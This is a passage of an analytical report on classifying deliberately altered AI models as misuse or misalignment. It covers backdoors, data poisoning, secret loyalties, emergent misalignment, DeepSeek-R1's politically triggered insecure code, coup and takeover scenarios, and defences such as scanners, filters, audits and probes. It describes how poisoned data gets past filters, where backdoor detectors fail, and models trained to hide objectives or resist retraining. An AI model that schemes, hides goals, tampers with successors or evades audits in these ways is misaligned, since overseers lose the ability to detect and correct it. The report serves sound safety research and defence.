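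Rates of around 5% are therefore weak evidence that the harmfulness of the data caused the misalignment. Higher rates are harder to explain this way. Wang and colleagues cite a 14-billion-parameter model that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. Tan and colleagues also found some misalignment after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, but none after training on popular ones. They suggest that the model picks up some ill intent even in data that is unusual but harmless, which would preserve the intent explanation but make it harder to test.

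Superficial features of the data can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. Training it on as few as 40 examples of good advice then seemed to reverse the misalignment. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers made the lengths similar. They tested only one model, and nobody has shown that length explains Wang and colleagues' result with secure code. Their finding is still a reason to be careful with claims that a few good examples are enough to reverse emergent misalignment.

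**Role-play.** Many of the answers sound like a villain in a film, and a model that talks about enslaving humanity may have no plan to do so. Betley and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and the toxic-persona feature fits that description. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* compared models trained on insecure code with the original models playing toxic characters on request. The fine-tuned models' answers bunched near the top of the scale, while the role-playing models gave more structured answers. This suggests that the fine-tuned models are not simply playing a villain as an ordinary model would, but it doesn't show that they have goals.

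Whether a model is playing a part may matter less than it seems if the model can run commands, because it can steal a password either way. It does matter for predicting what the model will do next. The best evidence of goal-directed behaviour comes from Anthropic's cheating model, which carried out long sequences of actions to obtain a reward.

Much of the research uses models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, but the evidence mostly suggests that larger models are less robust. Betley and colleagues found higher rates of misalignment in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than in weaker OpenAI models, and cite a study in which misalignment increased with size in two of three model families. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7%. Anthropic's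 model was larger still. However, misalignment fell in gpt-oss-120b, so size alone doesn't determine the result.

### What the person who chose the data wanted

Someone who trains a model on insecure code might be an attacker who wants flawed programs in other people's products. This attacker would not want the model to be broadly hostile, because that could expose the attack. The person might also be an employee who means no harm and is building a tool to test a company's defences. Betley and colleagues point out that companies commonly fine-tune models on narrow tasks, including security testing.

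An attacker who has read the research could choose narrow data to get the broad effect. Wang and colleagues warn that bad advice about cars, for example, might pass a filter designed to catch openly malicious examples. The three people could submit similar datasets and end up with similar models.

Soligo and colleagues report that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Someone who chose to train a model on insecure code before the first results appeared in February 2025 almost certainly did not foresee that it would become broadly misaligned. The effect has since become well known among researchers, but someone who knows about it may still not want it, and the training data show only the narrow harm they chose.

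## Arguments for misuse, for misalignment and for a mixed class

In case D, someone chose to train a model on insecure code, and the model also became hostile. Whether that counts as misuse, misalignment or both depends on which facts should determine the label. Few writers argue for one answer at length, so the three arguments here are reconstructed from definitions and remarks in works that mostly had other purposes.

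### The argument for misuse

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* comes closest to this view, but only for one kind of attack. If an attacker gives a model a narrow goal, such as hacking into a particular bank account, the essay regards that as "just classical misuse". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise files tampering under malicious use. A general version of the argument would be:

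1. A person chose the harm.
2. That person brought it about by means of an AI system.
3. Harm that a person deliberately brings about by means of an AI system is misuse.
4. Harm that is misuse is not also misalignment.
5. Therefore, harm from a deliberately altered model is misuse and not misalignment.

Premise 1 fails for part of case D. Whoever trained the model chose flawed code, but probably did not choose a model that tells an unhappy wife to hire a hitman. They could fairly be blamed for that advice, just as an arsonist who sets fire to one house is also to blame when the fire spreads next door. But being to blame for a result is different from choosing it, and the difference affects what the attacker does next. An attacker who wanted a hostile model would try to hide and preserve the hostility, whereas one who only wanted flawed code might be as alarmed by it as the developer.

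Premise 2 is doubtful when the attacker is absent and someone else is using the model. In case A, the users are contractors who have done nothing wrong, and the attacker may never run the assistant. But an attacker can bring about harm without being there, just as someone who plants a bomb brings about the explosion even if a passer-by sets it off. This comparison works well for a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed response.

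It works less well for the adviser in case B. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) compares a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. A state that recruits a spy is responsible for the spying, but the spy decides what to steal and when, so an investigator has to understand the spy as well as the state. How far the comparison applies to a model depends on how much the model decides for itself.

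The essay calls the bank-account attack misuse because the attacker relies on the model being unable to pursue its goal too far, and that reason supports this limit. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the same poisoning technique might produce a simple bias in today's models and sophisticated scheming in a more capable one. The same attack could therefore be only misuse with a weak model and something else with a strong one.

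Premise 3 stretches "misuse" to cover people who never use the system. Brundage and colleagues' definition of "malicious use" is already this broad. The broad definition is fine as long as nobody assumes that the user is the suspect. In case B, the ministry uses its adviser properly and is the victim, so closing the user's account, a normal response to misuse, would punish the ministry.

Premise 4 is the weakest. Google DeepMind's categories can overlap, and Grace describes an outcome that needs both a human misuser and a misaligned AI. The best reason to keep the premise is that "misalignment" sounds like an engineering fault, so the word would help an executive who deliberately planted a loyalty in a model avoid blame. But a company can record both that its model is misaligned and that its chief executive made it so. Without premise 4, the argument still shows that much planted harm is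 misuse, but not whether the model is also misaligned.

### The argument for misalignment

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the host, Daniel Filan, says that a secretly loyal AI is "basically just the same thing" as a deceptively misaligned one, as far as he can tell. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* similarly treats loyalty to a principal as one more item on Joe Carlsmith's list of five motives that might lead a model to scheme. The list includes an alien goal, a drive for power reinforced by training, and a desire for reward over a long period.

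Neither source extends the claim to every planted behaviour, and the essay also devotes a long passage to the differences that an attacker makes. The general argument would be:

1. The altered system acts against its developer and operator.
2. It does so because of its goals or dispositions.
3. A system is misaligned if its goals or dispositions depart from what those entitled to direct it intend.
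4. The cause of those goals or dispositions makes no difference to whether the system is misaligned.
5. Therefore, a deliberately altered system that behaves harmfully is misaligned.

Case C is a problem for premise 1 because the operator is the attacker, and only the developer has a complaint. Weakening the premise so that a model counts as misaligned if it acts against either party would cover too much. A hospital might retrain an open-weight model to discuss dangerous drug doses that the original refuses to mention. If the developer disapproved, the hospital's useful and well-behaved model would count as misaligned.

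Premise 2 raises the question of whether a triggered reflex involves a goal. Zeng and colleagues altered a few neurons to make a model issue one fixed command, and attributing goals to the model would not help explain that behavior. The premise also covers dispositions, which include reflexes. But a shopkeeper's rigged scales also have a disposition, to overcharge customers, and people don't call them misaligned.

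Lamerton and Roger place fixed-trigger backdoors, narrow secret loyalties and full secret loyalties on a single spectrum, ordered by how general the planted behaviour is. The spectrum has no obvious point where a reflex becomes a goal. People who call the whole spectrum "misaligned" must also apply the word to something like the rigged scales at one end, while those who reserve it for systems that choose among actions exclude the simplest backdoors. The wider usage is consistent, but it gives a defender little idea of what a "misaligned" model might do next.

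The usual objection to premise 3 is that the adviser in case B may be perfectly aligned with the foreign state. The word "entitled" answers this, since the state has no right to direct the ministry's adviser. A deeper version of the objection is that alignment researchers mostly study why training fails to produce the goal somebody wanted, and in case B training succeeded. In the online discussion of *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, one commenter says the threat depends on developers having become "decently good" at instilling goals. Better alignment methods should make accidental misalignment less likely, but they could also make secret loyalties easier to plant.

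That is a good reason to forecast the two risks separately. It does not make the adviser any better aligned with the ministry.

Davidson's reply to Filan is relevant to premise 4. Filan had suggested that the similarity gives some hope, because a company that managed to build a secretly loyal model should worry that the model was really pursuing a hidden goal of its own. Davidson replies that the company would know its model could deceive people, but might have good evidence that it was not inclined to deceive the company. The model also might not be very good at deception in general. The company could have taught it to pass the outside auditors' tests, but it would still fail harder internal tests that it had never practised.

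Davidson also expects secret loyalties to become feasible before accidental scheming, because a company could put a million AI systems to work on hiding a loyalty and deciding when the model should act on it. A model that schemed by itself would have to work this out without help.

The cause of a hidden goal therefore affects when such models are likely to appear and how far their makers can trust them. This is consistent with premise 4, which concerns only whether the finished model is misaligned. The cause can also be evidence about behaviour that nobody has observed yet. For example, if investigators learn that a foreign intelligence service planted the adviser's goal, they will have a good idea of which briefings to check for distortion.

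### Loyal AI and AI takeover

*AI-Enabled Coups* is about a person or small group using AI to seize power over a country, whereas in an AI takeover, misaligned systems seize power for themselves. One scenario from Davidson and colleagues shows how similar the two could look. The head of a fictional American AI project has his AI workforce make all future systems secretly loyal to him. The loyalty eventually reaches the military's drones and tanks, and he orders combat robots to surround the White House. If the systems were pursuing their own goal instead, most of these steps could be the same, but the robots at the end would not be taking his orders.

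Davidson and colleagues argue that the risk of a coup exists whether or not people learn to align AI systems. If people learn how, they can align the systems to one person. If they fail without noticing, somebody might stage a coup with systems that only appear loyal. The coup could succeed for a while, until the systems took power themselves. If the systems were obviously misaligned, people would be less likely to attempt a coup.

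The coup that ends in an AI takeover does not fit either argument very well. It was misuse because the plotter chose the coup, but the plotter did not choose to lose power to the AI systems. The misalignment argument explains why the plotter loses, but it leaves out the person who gave the systems control of the army.

Filan thinks that fear of this outcome should deter plotters. Even if the head of an AI company were 95% confident that a loyal model had no hidden goal of its own, he argues, a one-in-twenty chance of hastening an AI takeover would be a bad bet for someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replies that a company that has decided to deploy the model has already accepted a risk of misalignment, and that training it to be loyal need not increase that risk. He concedes that a plotter would probably have to push the model into the military faster than the company otherwise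 would. That might make a company that took misalignment seriously hold back, but Davidson assumes that companies will deploy their models everywhere because they are not very worried about misalignment.

### The argument for using both labels

To prevent AI-enabled coups, Davidson and colleagues recommend rules and guardrails against misuse, audits for hidden objectives, and strong information security. They don't discuss which label is correct, but their list borrows from both fields. Grace gives a more theoretical reason for a mixed view: outcomes come from the interplay of choices that different values drive, so it may not make sense to trace an outcome to one party's values. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* supplies the distinction between a goal's origin and its content. From these pieces one can build a third argument:

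1. How a harmful disposition arose and what the system is now disposed to do are separate questions.
2. The answer to each question affects what people should do.
3. A classification for deciding what to do should include every answer that affects the decision.
4. Therefore, people should classify a deliberately altered model by its origin and by its behaviour, and some models will count as both misuse and misalignment.

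One objection to premise 1 is that the two answers nearly always go together. The essay accepts that most hidden goals are likely to be either planted loyalties or accidental goals of some other kind, so it is reasonable to treat these as two categories. It argues, for example, that attackers are unlikely to plant a whole ideology, because few people who could subvert a training pipeline are committed to a deeply unpopular one, while many more are self-interested.

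But there are exceptions. The models in cases D and E can be equally hostile, though only one was made hostile on purpose. Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's opinions, apparently without anyone planning it. Even when the two answers are related, one is only evidence for the other. As the essay suggests, a model's loyalty to someone is stronger evidence of tampering when that person, such as an obscure engineer, rarely appears in the training data.

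A critic of premise 2 could say that the ministry will switch off a disloyal adviser whoever is responsible. It will, but the cause affects what the developer must do next. If somebody planted the disloyalty, the developer needs to find out how they got in and expect another attempt. There is no break-in to investigate if ordinary training caused it, but repeating that training could produce the same result. Even if the developer catches a culprit, the model still needs to be repaired.

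One objection to premise 3 is that the mixed class would be too broad to distinguish between cases, because almost any harm from AI involves both a human choice and a disposition in a model. If the class included Bob, who buys a dangerous business system in Grace's example, it would include a large part of the economy.

Two conditions would keep the class smaller. Someone must have deliberately changed the model or its training to make it behave harmfully, and the changed model must be disposed to act against people entitled to direct it. The first condition excludes a fraudster who has an unmodified chatbot write a phishing email. It also excludes Bob, who bought his system as it was, and the developer in case E.

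Banerjee and Aarne's term "integrity attack" might be a better name for the remaining cases, since a security team can use it without deciding whether a reflex counts as a goal. But the term also covers sabotage, and nobody can infer from it what a subverted model will do if it keeps running.

Banerjee and Aarne partly solve this by ranking the kinds of subversion. They consider ideological bias the least worrying because evaluators can find it by asking a model repeatedly about politics, and secret loyalties the most worrying in the long run because scheming is hard to detect. This ranking depends on behaviour, so although "integrity attack" describes the origin of the problem well, they too still have to ask how the model behaves once they have established that someone tampered with it.

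*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is narrower. It treats secret loyalties as a distinct threat because a loyalty, unlike emergent misalignment, benefits a specific principal, which gives defenders somewhere to start looking. This category fits case B but does not cover the insecure code in case D, which need not benefit anyone in particular.

### Verdicts on the five cases

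The table applies the four tests to each case. Case D has two rows because the person who chose the data may have wanted one harm but not the other.

| Harm | Who wanted it? | Does the system act against its developer and operator? | Does an attacker still direct it? | Would it continue without the attacker? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flawed code for contractors | The attacker | Both | No | Yes | Misuse and misalignment |
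| B: slanted briefings | The attacker | Both | Perhaps occasionally | Probably | Misuse and misalignment |
| C: help with a fraud | The operator, who is also the attacker | Developer only | Yes, with each request | Not unless somebody else uses the model | Misuse |
| D: insecure code | Whoever chose the data | Developer, and any operator who was not told | No | Yes | Misuse and misalignment |
| D: hostility on other subjects | Probably nobody | Both | No | Yes | Misalignment |
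| E: hostility after learning to cheat | Nobody | Both | There is no attacker | There is no attacker | Misalignment |

Whether case A is misalignment depends on whether a disposition without a goal counts. For anyone who reserves "misaligned" for systems with goals, case A is only an integrity attack. The flaws would remain in the contractors' software after the developer had withdrawn the assistant, and other criminals could find them even if the original attacker had gone.

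Case B would be closer to plain misuse if the adviser only obeyed instructions that followed a password, as in Davidson's obedience attack.

Case C is the only case in which every premise of the misuse argument holds fairly well. Even premise 4 causes little difficulty, because calling the model misaligned with its developer would not help anyone stop the fraud. If the buyer publishes the altered model and then disappears, each later fraud will still have its own human culprit.

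The first row for case D assumes that whoever chose the data wanted to harm somebody. If an employee trained the model to test a company's defences, the insecure code would be neither misuse nor misalignment, because the operator would have asked for it and meant no harm. The hostility would still be misalignment, because it would serve neither the employee nor the company.

### DeepSeek-R1: an unknown origin

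The verdicts above assume that investigators know what happened. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, but nobody has publicly established why.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the full open-weight model directly, so filters on DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the results. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and added details to the system prompt that were irrelevant to the programming, such as the type of organisation that wanted the code and where it was based. It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another AI model rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. Checked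 against a person's ratings of 85 answers, this AI judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

With no added details, R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, it did so in 27.2%. This is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the baseline, though CrowdStrike calls it an increase of almost 50%.

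The prompt about Tibet also differs from the baseline in two ways, because it mentions both Tibet and an industrial control system. An earlier *Washington Post* report on the research, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, gives a figure of 22.8% for industrial control systems in general. If the two reports used the same measure, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 points. With 250 prompts per combination, this would be 68 flawed answers instead of 57, which could easily be chance. The wider finding does not depend on this comparison, since CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure.

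R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. Its written reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. The researchers ran the model without any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from its weights. This is good evidence that R1 learned political restrictions in training, but not that anyone taught it to write bad code.

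#### Six possible explanations

According to the *Washington Post*, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers and other experts suggested three explanations. DeepSeek's model might be following government directives to sabotage disfavoured groups. The code in its training data from places such as Tibet might be less expert or even deliberately tampered with. Or the model might infer, without instructions, that a rebellious region should get flawed code.

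CrowdStrike's November report suggests emergent misalignment as another possible explanation. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate names such as Falun Gong with negative qualities, which might then have affected its code. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek specifically trained the model to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause. Lawfare repeats the emergent-misalignment explanation. FDD (2025), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, presents the finding as part of a growing threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" from Chinese models.

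Another possible explanation is that models are fragile to small changes in a prompt. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) studies how tiny random changes affect the security of code from several open-weight models, including an earlier DeepSeek one, and attributes the failures to fragility in ordinary use. CrowdStrike reasoned that irrelevant details should make no difference to an unbiased model, but that standard is too strict if models are this fragile. Random fragility would not, however, explain why politically sensitive subjects had a particularly large effect.

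| Explanation | Who chose the insecure code? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sabotage | DeepSeek or the Chinese government | Misuse, and misalignment with the operator |
| Political training that spread to code | Nobody, though somebody chose the political training | Misalignment, like the hostility in case D |
| Worse code from some regions in the data | Nobody | A flaw in the model's ability |
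| Tampering with that code before DeepSeek collected it | An outside attacker | Data poisoning, as in case A |
| The model's own inference about rebellious regions | Nobody | Misalignment |
| Fragility to irrelevant words | Nobody | Unreliability |

The evidence counts somewhat against sabotage. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1 wrote code for a Tibetan financial institution that was insecure and also wasn't valid PHP, the programming language it was supposed to use. A saboteur would want the victim to be able to run the program. The worst figure in the *Washington Post* report, 42.1%, was for the Islamic State, which many governments besides China's oppose. That fits a general association between disliked groups and bad code at least as well as a Chinese political campaign. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* reports that R1's most secure code was for the United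 States, which would make sense if the American code in its training data was better.

None of this is decisive. CrowdStrike gives baseline figures for two Western models but no figures for their code when the prompt contains the same political phrases. Those figures would help to show whether the cause is public code that many developers use or something DeepSeek did. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, said that people had worried about this kind of behaviour "largely without evidence". There is now evidence that the behaviour occurs, but very little evidence about whether anyone intended it.

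The misuse argument cannot be applied here because nobody knows whether premise 1 is true. The misalignment argument is easier to apply because it does not depend on who was responsible, but it still requires the behaviour to come from a disposition rather than incompetence. A company in Taiwan does not need to know the cause to follow CrowdStrike's recommendation and test the model thoroughly in the setting where it will be used, but a government considering sanctions against DeepSeek needs to know more. A classification with separate entries for origin and behaviour can serve both if it allows "unknown" as an entry.

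### When the attacker is an AI system

Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned AI agents in their list of attackers. Such an agent would have acquired its goal by accident, and might tamper with its successor's training so that the new model shared the goal. AI companies already use models for programming and want them to automate research, including alignment research, so without safeguards the agent would probably have plenty of opportunities. Banerjee and Aarne thought models were probably not yet capable of such tampering.

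The misuse argument fails for the new model because no person chose the harm. Changing "person" to "agent" in the premises would fix this, but the word "misuse" would then wrongly suggest a human culprit. The misalignment argument covers both models, but it treats the new model exactly like the one in case E. A developer who followed it might spend weeks looking for a badly designed reward and never check whether the old model had edited the training data.

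The term "integrity attack" works best in this case because it covers any unauthorised change, whether or not a human made it. Misuse can still be defined as harm that a person brings about. Under that definition, the attack that misaligned the new model was not misuse.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* contrasts human attackers with accidents of training. A human attacker can study the defences and plan around them, usually leaves traces in logs or data, and has a career and freedom to lose. An accident of training has no strategy, and penalties cannot deter it. A misaligned AI agent has features of both. It could plan around the defences and might leave traces, but the threat of prison would not deter it. It may care whether the developer retrains it or shuts it down, though that could make it more determined to hide.

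The verdict changes if people are involved as well:

- **Orders from a person.** A chief executive tells an obedient AI workforce to plant a loyalty in the next model. The workforce is a tool, and the executive is the attacker.
- **An inherited loyalty.** The next model plants the same loyalty in its own successor without further orders. A person made the original choice, but the tampering could now continue after that person's death.
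- **A bargain.** A comment on the essay imagines a chief executive making a deal with a scheming model, which then serves the executive for a time. The model has no loyalty in its weights for an auditor to find. This fits Grace's description of an outcome that needs both a misuser and a misaligned AI.

A model can also pass on a trait to another model without an attacker being involved. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing one on R1's answers. It showed much the same bias as R1, often in a more extreme form. DeepSeek may only have wanted a cheaper model that could reason like R1. If a new model shares a misaligned predecessor's goal, the resemblance alone does not prove tampering. Investigators would need further evidence, such as an unauthorised edit to the training data or a passage of the old model's reasoning that describes the plan.

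## Defences and the research areas they come from

An investigator can find an unauthorised edit to training data only if the developer kept a record of the authorised ones. Keeping such records is ordinary security work. Machine learning security researchers built most of the filters for poisoned data and the scanners for backdoors, while alignment researchers built most of the methods for finding hidden goals. Each defence depends on different information, and a defender without that information may learn very little when the defence finds nothing.

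### Controlling who can change a model

To secure a model, the developer has to decide who may change its weights and data, and needs a way to notice when anyone else does. These security measures don't require any understanding of what the model has learned.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve each new model before release, and that someone independent confirm that the model in use is the approved one. A hash, which is a short string calculated from a file, makes this check possible because it changes whenever the file does. The developer signs the hash of the approved weights and regularly compares it with the hash of the weights serving customers. If an intruder swaps in a poisoned model, or alters a few neurons as in the Lazarus attack, the two hashes will differ. To hide the change, the intruder would have to replace the signed hash too.

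Hashes are much less useful during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no approved version to compare them with. The developer could store the weights, data and random seeds for each step so that an auditor could repeat the run. But this would take an enormous amount of storage, and training runs are not normally repeatable.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping training data in storage that nobody can overwrite, with provenance records that state where each document came from, when the developer collected it and how it was later filtered or altered. If a model wrote the text, the record should name the model so that the developer can watch for subliminal learning. Developers can also test their data filter by planting samples they know are malicious. If the filter lets these through, someone may have tampered with it.

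A provenance record shows where a document came from, but not whether it is poisoned. In case A, the record would correctly list a public repository as the code's source. The record becomes useful once somebody discovers the flaw, because the developer can then look up everything else from the same accounts and every model trained on any of this data.

Employees with legitimate access can get past many of these controls. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want stronger insider-threat programmes, and suggest dividing the work on data filters among several teams so that few people know the whole system. They admit this slows the work and may make the filters worse. Requiring several approvals would also restrain a chief executive, but only if the other approvers are willing to refuse. None of this helps in case C, where the buyer controls their own copy of the model, or in case E, where everyone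 may have followed the rules.

### Filtering the training data

A data filter has to recognise poisoned documents with extremely high accuracy. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, an attacker would need to supply 25,000 to get past a filter that removes 99% of them, or 250,000 if it removes 99.9%. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that 250,000 such documents would contain about 287 million tokens, which is only 0.0003% of the 100 trillion training tokens they assume for a very large model.

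They conclude that even excellent filters let through enough poison to compromise a model. However, poisoning even a small share of the data can take an attacker a lot of work. Graf and colleagues' figures imply that an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 comments through one existing filtering process. Adding a filter that caught 99.9% of the remaining poison would raise this to about 190 million, which would be much harder to carry out unnoticed.

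Filters also discard good data by mistake. In this example, discarding 1% of the clean text would remove a trillion tokens. Banerjee and Aarne assume no such mistakes in their calculation, but they note that many filters which do well in small tests remove too much harmless text to be practical at full scale.

Filtering doesn't work when poisoned data looks like clean data. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects subliminal learning, inductive backdoors or the kind of poisoned answers Draganov and colleagues produced. They think it is more feasible to start from a particular bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and look for the training examples responsible. That approach would suit case D, where ordinary code-checking tools might flag many of the examples. The data used to train the adviser in case B could be much harder to recognise.

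### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

People who download or buy a model usually cannot inspect its training data. TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote, concentrated on this situation and developed two main ways to examine a finished model. Weight analysis searches the parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the defender has clean and poisoned examples to compare. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful as models grew.

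TrojAI scored detectors by ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

BAIT, the winning detector for language models in TrojAI's competition, looks for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, adding that sentence's first token after an ordinary prompt makes the rest unusually likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token and checks whether the model gives one continuation an unusually high probability. Its average score was 0.98 in tests on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for older methods, and it scored 1.00 in the competition.

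That competition used only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four best detectors, which all had perfect scores, on models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The test used only 12 such models, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors made little difference to most detectors. Still, an attacker may be satisfied with an unreliable backdoor, as with Hu and colleagues' hostile command.

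The detectors also tended to overfit to the models they were developed on, and natural trojans caused false alarms. Reese and colleagues say more work is needed in areas including models above about 7 billion parameters, reasoning models and agents.

#### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes how it works:

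1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. It searches these outputs for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its answers become less varied, and they differ sharply from its usual answers.
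4. It ranks the candidates by these signs.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In one backdoored model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though other models were less sensitive.

According to Matsuoka, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that produced insecure code, which varies from one program to the next. These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of raising none on 13 clean models, and it would be useless for scanning a public site with thousands of models.

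Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner also relies on the model having memorised the trigger as text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, however the user expressed it. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The test covered only the scanner's first step, but the later steps are unlikely to find a trigger that never appears in the outputs.

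#### Poison without a trigger

Trigger inversion cannot work if there is no trigger, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied models that insert an attacker's chosen content whenever they do a certain task, such as writing a short verse. They tried a published scanner that reconstructs triggers on 18 of these models, and it flagged none of them.

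One detection method compares a suspect fine-tuned model with its base model. It first picks the three tasks, out of 141, on which the two models' predictions differ most. Ordinary fine-tuning also causes such differences, so the method then samples answers from both models and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's answers and none of the base model's. In tests on 216 poisoned models, it detected stronger attacks more readily, and it raised few false alarms on clean models. Access to the models' internal activity did not help it find the poisoned task.

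Case A is difficult for all of these methods. Its trigger may be a general style of naming, and the assistant writes a different flaw for each program, so there may be no fixed string to find in either the trigger or the output. Sun and colleagues' method also requires a clean base model for comparison, but if the poison got in during pretraining, the base model has the same backdoor.

### Auditing for hidden objectives

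Alignment researchers have practised finding hidden goals through auditing games, in which one team gives a model a secret objective and other teams try to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. As Shah and colleagues summarise it, the first team trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The team also trained the model not to reveal this objective. The auditors could question the model, examine its internal activity or study its training data, depending on their access.

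Three of the four auditing teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026). Their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, which the fourth team could not access. With only four teams, differences in skill or other tools could also explain the result. But other experiments suggest that questioning a model is often not enough. *AuditBench* cites a study in which auditors who could only observe behaviour failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Lamerton and Roger's audits also failed when the testers did not know the principal.

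*AuditBench* offers a larger collection of models with hidden behaviours for comparing auditing tools. It trains the models to resist confessing, because a model that admits its hidden behaviour when asked is very easy to catch and a poor substitute for one that conceals it.

#### Probes of internal activity

A probe may be able to warn a defender when a backdoor activates, even if the defender has never found the trigger. Matsuoka describes probes that scored above 99% on a measure equivalent to ROC-AUC at predicting when models like those in *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave. Some of these probes were trained only on generic pairs of contrasting texts that contained no trigger.

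Other results depend much more on how the attacker trained the backdoor. In TrojAI's tests, probes averaged 0.998 when the planted response always came straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it came at random later points. Some probes had probably learned only to recognise the trigger word, so the evaluators added harmless look-alike words to the test. Building these probes also required examples with the trigger, which a real defender rarely has.

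A method that detects a trigger may not be able to stop the behaviour it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. Patterns extracted from the models' internal activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But these patterns did not necessarily control the response, and the researchers had to suppress other patterns to prevent the language switch.

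Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the situation that causes it, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger. This might work better when the backdoor is a reflex than when it is a loyalty, since a loyal model would have a reason to give a false answer.

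Because no method can show that a model is completely clean, developers also monitor models in use and restrict what they can do.

### How security decides what an audit can achieve

In his Forethought note, Davidson describes three situations an AI company might be in, which he calls Plans A, B and C. All three include audits of the trained model, but they differ in what the company's security makes possible.

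| | Audits the trained model | Prevents anyone from swapping the model in use | Keeps tamper-proof records of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

Under Plan C, an attacker can fine-tune a separate copy of the model to be loyal and deploy it after the audit. Even a perfect audit would miss this copy, because the auditors would have examined a different model. Access control and signed weights can prevent this swap. In January 2026, Davidson suspected that leading AI companies were vulnerable to it.

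Plan B ensures that customers use the model the auditors examined, but the auditors cannot study everything that went into it, and an attacker can choose any password as a trigger. Davidson suggests experiments in which defenders plant several passwords of their own and then train the model to ignore them, in the hope that it will also stop responding to the attacker's. Another idea is to plant a master password that overrides the others. He doubts that Plan B can reliably prevent a catastrophic attack.

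With Plan A, defenders can filter all the data before training and search it again if an audit finds something odd. Davidson thinks this gives them a strong advantage, though an attacker who can repeatedly test poisoned data against the filter might still get some past it. The company could respond by keeping the filter's details secret. It might also be more suspicious of data created partway through training, since an attacker with access to the unfinished model could tailor harmless-looking examples to it.

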